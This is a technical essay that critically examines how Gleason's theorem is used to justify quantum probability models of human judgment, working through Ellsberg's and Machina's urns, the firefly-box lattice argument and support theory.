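The squared projection is the trace formula for a pure state, but Gleason's theorem allows any density operator, including mixtures. In their textbook, Busemeyer and Bruza describe a squared projection and then quote Gleason's sentence that every measure on the subspaces "is derived in this fashion." In Gleason's paper, that sentence comes after he adds such measures with positive weights and arrives at the trace formula. Busemeyer and Bruza mention mixtures in a footnote.

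A pure state ψ gives probability 1 to its own ray, so a modeller who uses only pure states assumes that there is some question each person would answer with certainty. The theorem does not justify this assumption. No ray has a probability above 4/9 for the café's crowd of settled customers.

The pure state with complex coordinates (2/3, 2i/3, 1/3) gives the crowd's probabilities in both the drink question and the place question. A pure state with real coordinates can't, because the drink question forces the coordinates to be ±2/3, ±2/3 and ±1/3, and "here" then has probability 8/9 or 0 instead of 4/9. The modeller would need a third question to notice that the complex state doesn't describe the crowd, for example one with the answer (1, i, 0)/√2, which has probability 8/9 for this state and 4/9 for the crowd.

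Survey percentages are averages over people, so a mixed state is the natural description unless everyone starts in the same state. According to *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making* (2026), early models typically used only pure states, and mixed states came into regular use with the theory of open systems, which interact with their surroundings. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues call the density matrix the more general approach in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*.

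### The Ellsberg urn

Economists care about probabilities because people are supposed to use them to choose between bets. *From Ambiguity Aversion to a Generalized Expected Utility* (Aerts and Sozzo, 2015) uses Gleason's theorem to connect a quantum state with the probabilities behind such choices. Its main example is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets on the colour of a single ball drawn from the urn.

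| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Yellow or black | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would prefer "red" to "black", and "yellow or black" to "red or yellow". The preferred bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

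The two preferences conflict with subjective expected utility theory, in which a person has one probability for each colour and chooses the bet with the higher average utility. Preferring "red" to "black" requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring "yellow or black" to "red or yellow" requires P(yellow) + P(black) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first condition.

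Aerts and Sozzo presented the four bets to colleagues and friends. They report 57 participants, but their four groups add up to 59, which also fits their percentages. Of these, 34 showed Ellsberg's pattern and 12 showed the reverse. Another 6 preferred "red" and "red or yellow", and 7 preferred "black" and "yellow or black", both of which agree with expected utility. Overall, 68% preferred "red" to "black" and 69% preferred "yellow or black" to "red or yellow".

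The quantum model uses a complex three-dimensional space in which the rays (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) stand for red, yellow and black. Let R, Y and B be their projectors. Each bet becomes a matrix that multiplies each projector by the utility of the prize for that colour. The matrix for "red", for instance, is

F = u(100)R + u(0)Y + u(0)B,

where u(100) and u(0) are the utilities of $100 and nothing. Its expected utility in the state ρ is tr(ρF). For a pure state with coordinates a, b and c, this is |a|²u(100) + (|b|² + |c|²)u(0). The 30 red balls fix |a|² at 1/3, so the bet on "red" has the same value in every state, and so does "yellow or black". The values of the other two bets depend on how the remaining 2/3 splits between yellow and black.

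### Why one state is not enough

Subtracting the matrix for "black" from the matrix for "red" gives

[u(100) − u(0)](R − B).

The matrix for "red or yellow" minus the matrix for "yellow or black" equals the matrix for "red" minus the matrix for "black". In any state, pure or mixed, "red" is therefore better than "black" by the same amount as "red or yellow" is better than "yellow or black", so a person whose state stays the same cannot show Ellsberg's pattern.

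All four bets concern one basis, and within one basis the trace formula gives ordinary probabilities. The probabilities of red, yellow and black are the diagonal entries of ρ, which are non-negative and add up to 1, and the probability of "yellow or black" is the sum of the last two. Conversely, any three such numbers p, q and s come from a state, for example the vector (√p, √q, √s). The restrictions in Gleason's theorem come from relations between different bases, so with a single basis it allows every distribution that classical probability allows.

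If we read the preferences in Ellsberg's pattern as probabilities in one state, they violate the theorem's assumptions. They amount to judging red more likely than black, and also "not red" more likely than "not black". Additivity and noncontextuality together require P(not red) = 1 − P(red), and likewise for black, so the two judgments contradict each other.

Aerts and Sozzo therefore let the state change. Before anyone mentions a bet, the state is (1, 1, 1)/√3, which corresponds to 30 balls of each colour. Thinking about a pair of bets changes the state, and the two pairs lead to different states. Aerts and Sozzo first show that extreme states would be enough to produce the preferences. If there were no black balls, "red" would clearly be a better bet than "black", and if there were no yellow balls, "yellow or black" would clearly be a better bet than "red or yellow".

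They then fit two perpendicular states to their data. They require the difference in expected utility between "red" and "black" to be 0.68 in the first state, and the difference between "yellow or black" and "red or yellow" to be 0.69 in the second. In their solution, the utility gap u(100) − u(0) is 2.373, and the urn has on average 55.8 yellow and 4.2 black balls in the first state, and 3.8 yellow and 56.2 black balls in the second.

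These numbers depend heavily on how Aerts and Sozzo set up the fit. For symmetry, they chose the complex phases of the yellow and black coordinates so that both differ by the same angle between the two states. With other phases, any larger utility gap also works. A gap of 4 would give about 45 yellow and 15 black balls in the first state, and about 15 yellow and 45 black in the second. The phases don't affect the value of any bet. They serve only to make the states perpendicular, which neither the data nor the theorem requires.

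It is also odd to set a difference in expected utility equal to the share of people who prefer a bet. If the participants had split evenly between "red" and "black", the same equation would give "red" an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0. If everyone in the first state had maximised expected utility, they would all have chosen "red", but 32% did not.

### What Gleason's theorem contributes to the model

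Aerts and Sozzo say that, because of Gleason's theorem, states and probability distributions correspond one to one. They take a state's distribution to be the person's subjective probabilities.

A state determines a distribution even in two dimensions, and this direction is easy to prove. Gleason proved the harder converse. Some distributions come only from mixed states, so the theorem doesn't give every distribution a unit vector. Aerts and Sozzo acknowledge that the theorem has a more general form.

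The correspondence also requires a probability for every ray in the space. The probabilities of the three colours don't determine the state, because they don't fix its phases. To recover the state, we would also need probabilities for rays such as the one halfway between yellow and black. It is hard to say what a bet on that ray would be, since every ball in the urn is red, yellow or black and no draw could settle the bet.

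The model most needs a rule for how the state changes, and the theorem doesn't provide one because it applies to each state separately. Aerts and Sozzo see it as an advantage that their model can also describe people who seek ambiguity or follow expected utility. It can do so because the modeler can choose the two states freely.

Some theories do predict the change. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people consider a set of possible distributions and judge each bet by its worst case. If the set contains every possible mix of yellow and black balls, the worst case for "black" is an urn with no black balls, and the worst case for "red or yellow" is an urn with no yellow balls. These are the two extreme states of the quantum model. Their theory uses only ordinary probabilities and predicts which distribution a person will use for each bet.

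We could also keep the state fixed and rotate the colour rays instead. If a rotation takes the original state to the state for the first pair of bets, then applying the opposite rotation to the rays gives the same probabilities. The trace formula then connects the different bases through a single state, but "black" no longer has a single projector, because its ray differs between the two pairs of bets. The modeller has to represent the effect of the choice in either the state or the rays, and can fit it to the data in both cases.

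In *Modeling Human Decision-making*, Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018) stress that they use a state to describe the situation put to people, here the urn, not anyone's beliefs. Beliefs enter through the interaction between the person and the situation. Most other quantum modellers use the state to represent the person's state of mind. Both readings are compatible with Gleason's theorem, in which ρ only summarises probabilities.

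### Quantum expected utility

Aerts and Sozzo generalise the urn model into what they call quantum expected utility theory. A bet is a matrix F = u(x₁)P₁ + … + u(xₙ)Pₙ, where the projectors P₁ to Pₙ represent mutually exclusive events that cover all possibilities, and u(xᵢ) is the utility of prize xᵢ. A person in state ρ prefers bet F to bet G if tr(ρF) is larger than tr(ρG), a rule that Aerts and Sozzo state for pure states. They call the theory descriptive and say that a normative version would need axioms linking preferences to expected utilities. The economist Vladimir Danilov and co-authors later took up that task.

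They also apply the theory to an urn that the economist Mark Machina proposed in 2009. It holds ten balls that are red or yellow and ten that are black or green, with both proportions unknown.

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| 2 | $0 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 3 | $25 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| 4 | $25 | $25 | $50 | $0 |

Swapping red with green and yellow with black turns bet 1 into bet 4, and bet 2 into bet 3. Since people know equally little about both halves of the urn, someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should prefer bet 4 to bet 3. But under expected utility, someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must think yellow is more likely than black, and so should prefer bet 3 to bet 4. Choquet expected utility, a theory that economists had used to explain Ellsberg's pattern, makes a similar prediction. In an experiment by Olivier L'Haridon and Lætitia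 Placido, the choices of 68 of 94 students contradicted this prediction.

The quantum model of this urn has four dimensions, one for each colour, and again needs two states. The fitted numbers are roughly 10 yellow, 3 black and 7 green balls for the first pair of bets, and 10 red, 8 black and 2 green balls for the second. Swapping the colours in the first state would give 7 red, 3 yellow and 10 black balls, so the fitted states lack the symmetry that explains the preferences. The fit could not have revealed this, because the bets in each pair differ only in the prizes for yellow and black, so the fit depends only on the difference between those two probabilities.

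The theorem would give quantum expected utility a testable prediction if people bet on incompatible questions while their state stayed the same. In the café, for example, the probabilities of "coffee", "tea" and "here" determine the probability of the ray (2, 1, 0)/√5, so the values of bets on those three answers would determine the value of a bet on the ray. Any other value would refute the theory. To test this, we would need a question with this ray as an answer.

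### Dimensions of published models

Gleason's theorem applies to a model only if its space has at least three dimensions, and it restricts the probabilities only if the model uses more than one basis. Few of the standard examples clearly satisfy both conditions.

| Model | Dimensions | Bases |
|---|---|---|
| Usual drawing of the Linda task | 2 | 2 |
| Usual drawing of the Clinton and Gore questions | 2 | 2 |
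| Franco's simplest version of the Linda task | 2 | 2 |
| Aerts and Sozzo's model of the Ellsberg urn | 3 | 1 |
| Aerts and Sozzo's model of the Machina urn | 4 | 1 |
| Busemeyer and Bruza's juror choosing a verdict | 3 | 1 |
| Busemeyer and Bruza's game in which each player has three moves | 3 | 1 per player |
| The 2009 model with a memory trace as its state | 3 | 2 |

Some models use many more dimensions. Busemeyer and Bruza also describe a juror whose belief in guilt lies on a scale from 0 to 100, which takes 101 dimensions. Brody (2023), in *Quantum formalism for the dynamics of cognitive psychology*, represents a person's state of mind about a range of choices as a vector in a high-dimensional space.

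The two-dimensional drawings simplify larger models. Pothos and Busemeyer call their drawing of the Linda task a toy version of a 2011 model in which "feminist" and "bank teller" can be subspaces of any dimension. In their overview, Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues call a similar drawing a "caricature" that uses single rays for the answers, a real plane instead of a complex space of any dimension, and a state vector instead of a density matrix. *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making* objects that pictures of a vector being projected in a plane add to the mystery of quantum models.

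The drawings work so well because any two subspaces split the whole space into perpendicular lines and planes, as the French mathematician Camille Jordan showed in 1875. In every plane, each subspace appears as a single ray. A model with two yes/no questions therefore behaves like a weighted average of two-dimensional drawings with different angles, however many dimensions it has.

The larger space does let a modeller appeal to Gleason's theorem, provided that every other ray in it also has a consistent probability. But the explanation of the Linda task doesn't need the squared length. In the usual plane, suppose "not a bank teller" is at 0°, "bank teller" at 90°, "feminist" at 40° and the state at 10°. The trace formula then gives the following probabilities:

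- "bank teller" on its own: cos² 80° = 0.03
- "feminist": cos² 30° = 0.75
- "bank teller" after the answer "feminist": cos² 50° = 0.41

The trace formula gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31 for answering "feminist" and then "bank teller", ten times the probability of "bank teller" alone. The fourth-power rule, which Gleason's theorem can't exclude in a plane, gives 0.90 × 0.33 = 0.30 for the combination and 0.001 for "bank teller" alone. The conjunction fallacy comes from the order of the projections and the angles between the rays, and it appears under both rules.

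Answers to single questions don't distinguish the rules either. In Moore's poll, as Pothos and Busemeyer report it, 50% of respondents called Clinton honest when that question came first, and 60% called Gore honest when his came first. A model in a plane can fit these two numbers by adjusting the state and the angle between the directions for the two "yes" answers. Any rule under which the probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the angle between the state and an answer's direction grows from 0° to 90° can therefore reproduce them exactly.

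### Assuming the projectors

Gleason's theorem fixes the probability rule only if the modeller represents answers by projectors and gives each projector a single probability. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) makes the point about single probabilities, and proposes rules for decisions that give the trace formula only as a special case. In other cases, people may have imprecise probabilities. This would suit Ellsberg's urn, where people know only that the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. A person who doesn't settle on a number in that range has no single probability for the black projector, so the theorem does not apply.

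Using projectors is also a modelling choice. Busemeyer and Bruza accept that incompatible questions alone do not require quantum probability, since other generalised theories of probability could describe them. They also favour quantum models because these can be smaller than classical ones. If each of five players in a game has three possible moves, a classical model needs a joint distribution over 3⁵ = 243 combinations, while a quantum model can use one three-dimensional space with a different basis for each player. The drawback is that nobody can be certain about all five players at once. The smaller model is a reason to try projectors, but it doesn't show that people's answers have the structure of projectors.

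*Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (2024) also rejects the step from non-classical data to a Hilbert space, and suggests that some more general theories may fit human decisions better. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) proves that a classical model can always reproduce the results of such experiments if answering can change the person's state. The findings on human judgment rule out only classical models in which answering leaves the state unchanged. In the Ellsberg model, for example, two ordinary probability distributions, one for each pair of bets, give the same values as the two quantum states.

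Helland (2024), in *On probabilities in quantum mechanics*, suggests basing quantum models of cognition on a different derivation of the Born rule, which starts from a person's decisions and applies only to someone with two related variables in mind. Aerts and colleagues try to justify the use of Hilbert space itself. They describe any situation put to people by its states, contexts and properties, concepts that physicists in Geneva and Brussels first developed for laboratory measurements. If these satisfy suitable axioms, Hilbert space is the only possible representation.

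## Can the space of projectors be derived from the way people answer questions?

Gleason's theorem assumes that projectors represent the answers. In *The (virtual) conceptual necessity of quantum probabilities in cognitive psychology*, Blutner and beim Graben (2013) tried to justify this assumption for people's answers to questions. The phrase "conceptual necessity" comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A property is conceptually necessary if it follows from the general design of a system, so it needs no justification from particular findings.

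Blutner and beim Graben later set out the argument in full. The answers to a single question form a Boolean algebra, in which "and", "or" and "not" obey the ordinary rules of logic. Limited mental capacity prevents people from taking up every perspective at once, so they never merge these algebras into a single Boolean algebra. The algebras, joined where the questions share answers, form an orthomodular lattice, a looser kind of logic defined below. Theorems by the physicist Constantin Piron and the mathematician Maria Pia Solèr then turn the lattice into the projectors on a Hilbert space, and Gleason's theorem supplies the probabilities.

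Physicists in Geneva had used this route to justify quantum mechanics. The psychological version differs in its explanation of incompatibility. Blutner and beim Graben think two questions can be incompatible because a person cannot do both tasks at the same time, whereas incompatibility in physics does not result from the observer's lack of skill.

### The firefly box

Their main illustration is a box that the mathematicians David Foulis and Charles Randall introduced. A firefly moves inside it, and an observer can look through the front window or the side window, but not both at once. The glass is frosted, so the observer sees only whether there is a light and which half of the window it is in. The front window has the answers a (left), b (right) and n (no light), and the side window has c, d and n. Five possible worlds cover all the relevant cases, and they match the five possibilities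 in the café of the first section.

| World | Front window | Side window | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | coffee here |
| 2 | b | c | tea here |
| 3 | a | d | coffee to go |
| 4 | b | d | tea to go |
| 5 | n | n | nothing |

A testable proposition is a set of worlds that one of the windows can distinguish from the rest. For example, the answer a is the set {1, 3}. Each window can test eight propositions, and the two windows have four in common: n, "lit" (worlds 1 to 4), the always-true proposition and the always-false one. There are therefore twelve testable propositions.

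In a lattice, any two propositions x and y have an "or", written x ∨ y, which is the strongest proposition that both of them imply. They also have an "and", written x ∧ y, which is the weakest proposition that implies both. An orthomodular lattice also has a negation x′ for each x, with the usual properties, and obeys the rule

y = x ∨ (x′ ∧ y) whenever x implies y.

Boolean algebras obey a stronger rule, the distributive law, which fails for the firefly. Under that law, a ∨ (a′ ∧ d′) would equal (a ∨ a′) ∧ (a ∨ d′). The sets for a′ and d′, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 5}, share worlds 2 and 5. But {2, 5} cannot be tested through either window, so a′ ∧ d′ is only n, and the left side is {1, 3, 5}. The right side, however, is always true, because a ∨ a′ is always true and so is a ∨ d′, since no smaller testable proposition follows from both a and d′.

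The subspaces of a Hilbert space also form an orthomodular lattice, in which "or" is the span of two subspaces, "and" is their intersection, and negation is the perpendicular subspace. The firefly's propositions fit into three-dimensional space the same way the café's do, with n as the shared axis and the other two axes rotated by some angle.

The firefly is still a classical system, since it always has a definite position, and a third window in the ceiling would reveal its quadrant and restore ordinary logic. Svozil's *Faithful orthogonal representations of graphs from partition logics* (2018) describes an urn with the same logic. Each ball carries one orange and one blue symbol, and the observer must choose glasses that show only the orange symbols or only the blue ones.

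Blutner and beim Graben ask whether watching for longer would also restore ordinary logic. They suppose that the firefly flies in a circle at constant speed. If it blinks every half turn, an observer at the front window sees it alternate between left and right forever and learns nothing about the side view. If it blinks every quarter turn, two successive blinks reveal the quadrant, and the two questions become compatible. Incompatibility in this example depends on how much an observer can find out, so the example is a plausible model for people with limited attention.

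### What Piron and Solèr require

Piron's theorem of 1964 gives conditions under which an orthomodular lattice consists of the subspaces of a generalised Hilbert space, whose coordinates may come from an unusual number system. Solèr showed in 1995 that if such a space contains an infinite sequence of perpendicular vectors of equal length, the coordinates must be real numbers, complex numbers or quaternions. In the table, an atom is a most specific proposition, such as a or n.

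| Condition | Meaning | Does the firefly lattice meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and atomic | "And" and "or" exist for any collection of propositions, and an atom implies every proposition that is not always false | Yes |
| Covering law | If an atom x does not imply y, no proposition lies strictly between y and x ∨ y | Yes |
| Irreducible | The lattice does not split into independent parts | No |
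| Length of at least four | Four or more atoms exclude one another | No, only three do |
| Solèr's condition | There are infinitely many perpendicular vectors of equal length | No |

The lattice splits because n is an answer to both questions and so is compatible with every proposition. Each proposition combines two independent choices, whether to include n and which of six propositions about a lit firefly to include (a, b, c, d, "lit" or none). This gives all 2 × 6 = 12 propositions. Blutner and beim Graben mistakenly write that the lattice is irreducible.

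According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*, theorists usually regard irreducibility as a harmless condition, because they can split a reducible system and apply Piron's theorem to each part. Splitting does not help here, because the parts are a single answer, n, and a plane with two bases. The plane has at most two mutually perpendicular atoms, and Gleason's theorem fails in that case. Adding more questions does not help either if they all offer two opinions and the same "no opinion" answer, because each new question only adds another basis to the plane.

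No finite list of questions can satisfy Piron's conditions. The classification in *Quantum logic. A brief outline* implies that a finite lattice obeying the covering law is always a product of simple yes/no algebras and lattices like the firefly's plane, with some number of bases. An irreducible lattice that obeys this law and has four perpendicular atoms must therefore contain infinitely many propositions.

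The covering law is also hard to justify. In a Hilbert space it means that adding a new ray to a subspace raises the dimension by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds no simple and fully convincing argument for it in general. Piron and others derived it from assumptions about how a test changes the state. In effect, they assumed that a pure state, meaning one that is as specific as possible, stays pure after the test. A psychologist would have to assume that answering a question never turns a person's pure state into a mixed one.

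Solèr's condition rules out every model with finitely many dimensions, including the café and Busemeyer and Bruza's juror with 101 levels of belief. Without it, Piron's theorem allows a four-dimensional space with only rational coordinates, which Gleason's theorem does not cover. Infinite dimension alone does not guarantee an ordinary Hilbert space either, since Hans Keller found an infinite-dimensional orthomodular space that is not one, as *Orthomodularity in infinite dimensions; a theorem of M. Solèr* recounts. Aerts and Van Steirteghem (2000), in *Quantum axiomatics and a theorem of M.P. Solèr*, replace Solèr's condition with a symmetry condition, but their space still has infinitely many dimensions. In one version, for any two perpendicular atoms, some symmetry of the space must turn one into the other.

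### Which probabilities the firefly allows

Suppose the firefly is dark a fifth of the time and in world 1 the rest of the time. Then P(n) = 0.2, P(a) = P(c) = 0.8, and b and d never occur. These probabilities are additive and noncontextual on the lattice, and they come from an ordinary probability distribution over the five worlds.

The trace formula rules out these probabilities at any nonzero angle between a and c. Since b and d have probability 0, every pure state in the mixture must be perpendicular to both. But b and d span the plane, so the only such state is n, which would make P(n) equal to 1. If the angle is 45° and P(n) is 0.2, the highest value P(a) and P(c) can both reach is 0.68.

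More generally, with P(n) fixed at 0.2, the lattice allows P(a) and P(c) to take any values between 0 and 0.8, independently of each other. A classical model can produce every such pair, for example by choosing the two halves of the box independently. Plotted as points, these pairs fill a square. The trace formula allows only the pairs within an ellipse inside that square, which covers 79% of the square's area when the angle is 45° and 39% when it is 15°.

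Blutner and beim Graben avoid the conflict by calculating the angle from the probabilities:

φ = arccos √(P(c)/(1 − P(n))) − arcsin √(P(b)/(1 − P(n))).

For the firefly that stays in world 1, the angle is 0°, so a and c are the same ray. If the firefly instead divides its lit time equally between worlds 1 and 3, P(a) is still 0.8 but P(c) falls to 0.4, and the angle becomes 45°. They welcome this as a way to interpret a parameter that other modellers merely fit. But the windows are the same in both cases, and only the firefly's habits have changed. In a quantum model, the questions fix the angle, and only the state may vary from one firefly to another. If the angle may vary too, the formula fits any three probabilities and predicts nothing.

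Svozil concludes that, in general, the logical structure of a set of questions does not determine the type of probability. A clearer example is the ring of five three-answer questions, described earlier, in which each question shares one answer with the next. Neighbouring shared answers exclude each other, so at most two of the five can be true at once, and in a classical model their probabilities add up to at most 2. The trace formula allows a total of up to √5, or about 2.24, and Wright's assignment of 1/2 to each gives 2.5. The same questions are therefore compatible with all three rules.

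### Do questions always join into an orthomodular lattice?

It is a theorem that every orthomodular lattice is a union of Boolean algebras. The argument from capacity needs the converse, which is false.

One of Blutner and beim Graben's psychological examples is a counterexample. In a standard model of quick decisions, a person accumulates evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the total must reach 10 for "yes" and −10 for "no" when the person is told to be accurate, but only 5 and −5 when told to be fast. Each instruction divides the scale into three intervals, and Blutner and beim Graben treat the two divisions as incompatible perspectives whose union is an orthomodular lattice.

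A score of at least 10 implies a score of at least 5. The orthomodular rule then requires "at least 5" to be equivalent to "at least 10" combined with some testable proposition about scores from 5 up to 10. Neither division contains such a proposition, so the rule fails. Ignoring implications between the two divisions would satisfy the rule but violate the covering law. The only proposition that follows from each of "at least 10" and "at least 5" would be the one that is always true, and "above −5" lies strictly between it and "at least 5". In three-dimensional space, two distinct rays span a plane, but no question here has that plane as an answer.

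The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another set of questions that do not fit together, which we translate into a café menu. The waiter asks some customers "Soup, salad or neither?", others "Salad, bread or neither?" and others "Bread, soup or neither?" Every customer tosses a coin to choose between the two dishes offered. Soup, salad and bread then each have probability 1/2 in both questions where they occur, and "neither" always has probability 0.

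These answers are additive and noncontextual, but no density operator produces them. Any two of the dishes exclude each other, so in a Hilbert space the three projectors would be mutually orthogonal and their probabilities could add up to at most 1, but the coin-tossers' probabilities add up to 1.5. No classical distribution over fixed preferences produces these answers either. The propositions do not even form a lattice, because "soup" and "bread" both imply "soup or bread" and "not salad", and no question establishes that "soup or bread" implies "not salad" or the reverse.

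Limited capacity therefore explains why people might not have a single Boolean algebra of answers, but not why the algebras they do have should fit together like subspaces.

### Risk and ignorance

Blutner and beim Graben also use Gleason's theorem to connect pure states with risk, where people know the chances, and mixtures with ignorance, where they do not.

Their example is a version of Ellsberg's urn with 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. If j balls are green, the state for a bet on green is the pure state with coordinates √(j/300) and √(1 − j/300). The matrix for the bet pays 1 for green and 0 otherwise, but also has a number α in its off-diagonal entries. The value of the bet is then

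j/300 + 2α√(j(300 − j))/300.

Since j could be anything from 0 to 200, Blutner and beim Graben average over all 201 possibilities, which gives 1/3 + 0.83α. For red, where the number is known to be 100, the same formula gives 1/3 + 0.94α, so red is the better bet if α is positive. The bets that win on two colours have the value 2/3 + 0.94α if the chance is known and 2/3 + 0.83α if it is not. A single α therefore accounts for both of Ellsberg's preferences, whereas Aerts and Sozzo needed two states.

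The result comes from the curve √(j(300 − j)), which is concave, so averaging over many urns gives less than a single urn with the average composition. Any other strictly concave curve would produce the same effect with ordinary probabilities. Gleason's theorem has no bearing on α or on the choice of 201 equally likely urns.

Mixtures also correspond only loosely to ignorance. If customers watched someone draw the number of green balls by a fair lottery, they would know all the chances and face only risk, but the state would be the same mixture, because a density operator does not show whether its weights come from a known lottery or from a guess.

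### How many questions are enough?

Gleason's theorem requires probabilities for every projector, and its conclusion can fail for a smaller set, even an infinite one. An example is the set of rays in three-dimensional space whose unit vectors have rational coordinates, such as (1, 2, 2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3 and (2, −2, 1)/3, which form a basis. In lowest terms, exactly one of the three numerators is odd. Perpendicular rays have their odd numerators in different places, since otherwise their inner product could not be zero. If we assign probability 1 to every ray whose third numerator is odd and 0 to the others, every basis made of these rays contains exactly one 1.

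Every ray on the sphere has some of these rays as close to it as we like, yet no density operator gives these values. The physicist David Meyer used this rule in 1999 to argue that measurements of finite precision cannot rule out fixed answers.

A finite list can do better if it contains the right rays. In 1998 Itamar Pitowsky proved what he called the logical indeterminacy principle. For any two rays that are neither identical nor perpendicular, such as "coffee" and "here", there is a finite set of rays containing both that constrains every additive and noncontextual rule. If the rule gives "coffee" probability 1, it must give "here" a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The principle goes further than the Kochen–Specker theorem because it limits all probabilities, not only assignments of 0 and 1.

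*Generalizations of Kochen and Specker's Theorem and the Effectiveness of Gleason's Theorem* (Hrushovski and Pitowsky, 2003) contains a simpler construction, which chains together great-circle descents of six rays each. It also shows that finite sets of rays can force the trace formula to any desired accuracy, provided that the probabilities on the set are exactly additive and noncontextual. For example, if "coffee" is certain, some finite set guarantees that the probability of another ray is within 0.01 of the squared cosine of its angle with the "coffee" ray. If no ray is certain, the set must include five rays whose probabilities determine the state. The argument gives only approximate agreement because the proof of Gleason's theorem reaches the exact formula through a limit. Hrushovski and Pitowsky describe a general algorithm for finding such sets but do not give an explicit set, and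 the algorithm may take too long to run in practice.

The firefly's five rays are not such a set, since they allow a and c both to be certain. Adding more questions that contain n doesn't help, because their other answers all lie in the plane perpendicular to n. The chains of descents leave that plane, so a psychologist would need to find many questions whose answers lie between "coffee" and "nothing".

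These results depend on finite dimension, which creates a difficulty for the route through Solèr's theorem. Aubone and Iovino (2026), in *Finite refutations in countably additive quantum probability*, study the infinite-dimensional case, where additivity must also hold for infinite lists of perpendicular answers. Suppose a rule gives every finite-dimensional subspace probability 0 and its perpendicular complement probability 1. On any finite list of these subspaces, the rule agrees with any pure state perpendicular to all the finite-dimensional ones. But no density operator agrees with the rule on all of them, because each ray of a basis would have probability 0 and these probabilities could not add up to 1.

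Aubone and Iovino also prove that no finite part of their axioms for infinite-dimensional quantum probability contradicts the hypothesis that every probability is 0 or 1, although all the axioms together do. A questioner can still reach a contradiction by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The questioner first asks for finitely many rays of a basis that together have probability close to 1, then picks one of them, and finally asks about 18 rays in a four-dimensional space containing it. This questioning always ends in a contradiction after finitely many steps, but no finite list of questions written in advance works for every respondent.

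### Helland's route through decisions

*A new foundation of quantum decision theory* (Helland, 2023) derives a Hilbert space without using lattices, and the derivation works in finite dimensions. A decision variable has one value for each action a person could take. It is accessible if the person can make the decision, and maximal if one more possible action would make the decision too hard. Helland assumes that all accessible variables are functions of one large inaccessible variable, which might combine a person's past experience and free will.

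If a person faces two different maximal decisions with r options each, and neither determines the other, then there is an r-dimensional Hilbert space in which every accessible variable has its own matrix. The eigenvectors of a maximal variable's matrix represent its possible answers. To get probabilities, Helland assumes that all the evidence in an experiment lies in the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under each possible value of the variable, and that the person follows ideals we can model as a perfectly rational being who never accepts a series of bets that guarantees a loss. From these assumptions Helland derives additivity for effects, and Busch's theorem then gives the trace formula.

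Helland applies the theory to a doctor who must decide quickly about two medicines. The projectors for "A helps" and "B helps" need not commute, so the doctor may judge "A helps and then B helps" more probable than "B helps".

The firefly box meets the conditions for the Hilbert space. The inaccessible variable is the world, and the views through the two windows are maximal variables with three values each. Swapping worlds 2 and 3 turns one view into the other, which is the kind of relation Helland requires between maximal variables. So the firefly has a three-dimensional Hilbert space too, and it can still have P(a) = P(c) = 0.8 and P(n) = 0.2.

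The assumptions about evidence and rationality would therefore have to exclude these numbers, but they cannot do so with only two variables. Busch's theorem needs a probability for every effect, and two decisions supply probabilities only for the sharp and blurred versions of two bases. If a coin toss decides which window to use, the resulting effect is ½A + ½C, where A and C are the projectors for a and c, and its probability in the firefly example is 0.8. To show that this is too high, we would need to compare it with a third question whose blurred version has the same matrix, as with the two waiters in the café.

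## Do people's answers satisfy the theorem's assumptions?

Even if projectors are the right way to represent answers, the probabilities must also be additive and noncontextual for Gleason's theorem to apply. Psychologists have data relevant to both assumptions, although they collected most of it for other reasons.

When people make choices, noncontextuality can fail, but additivity hardly can. If every café customer gives exactly one answer to "Coffee, tea or nothing?", the shares add up to 1. The share for "a drink" is the coffee share plus the tea share, because the owner finds it by adding the two counts. If the owner asked a separate group "A drink or nothing?", the share for "a drink" might be different. In that case the shares would still add up to 1 within each question, but the probability of "a drink" would depend on the question, which violates noncontextuality. When people instead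 state probabilities as numbers, the numbers for coffee, tea and "nothing" need not add up to 100%.

### Stated probabilities

In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people estimated what percentage of couples have a given number of children. Each person used the last digit of their own telephone number as the number of children, so nobody could think that the researchers had picked it for a reason. The three most accurate people would win $10 each. The average estimates for the digits 0 to 9 should have added up to about 100%. According to a passage quoted in the course slides *PO 4700*, the means added up to 199% and the medians to 180%. The estimates for 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, each above 25%, added up to 145% on their own, so the excess didn't come only from overestimating rare events.

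Tversky and Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Someone who judges a hypothesis H against an alternative A compares the support s for each:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

A vague description such as "a drink" brings less support to mind than "coffee or tea". Spelling out ("unpacking") a hypothesis H therefore raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternative A lowers the judged probability of H. The judged probabilities of H and A always add up to 1, but those of three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses can add up to more than 1.

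A version of this theory fits the café example. In it, the support for an answer is the square root of the answer's probability under the trace formula. For the undecided customer, "coffee" has support 2/3 and "not coffee" √5/3, so the judged probability of coffee is 0.47. Tea also gets 0.47 and "nothing" gets 0.26, so the three sum to 1.21. "Some drink" gets 0.74, although coffee and tea together get 0.94. As long as the customer judges each answer only against its denial, the judged probability depends only on the projector, and the probabilities of yes and no always sum to 1. The failure of additivity shows only when an answer is compared with the finer answers that make it up.

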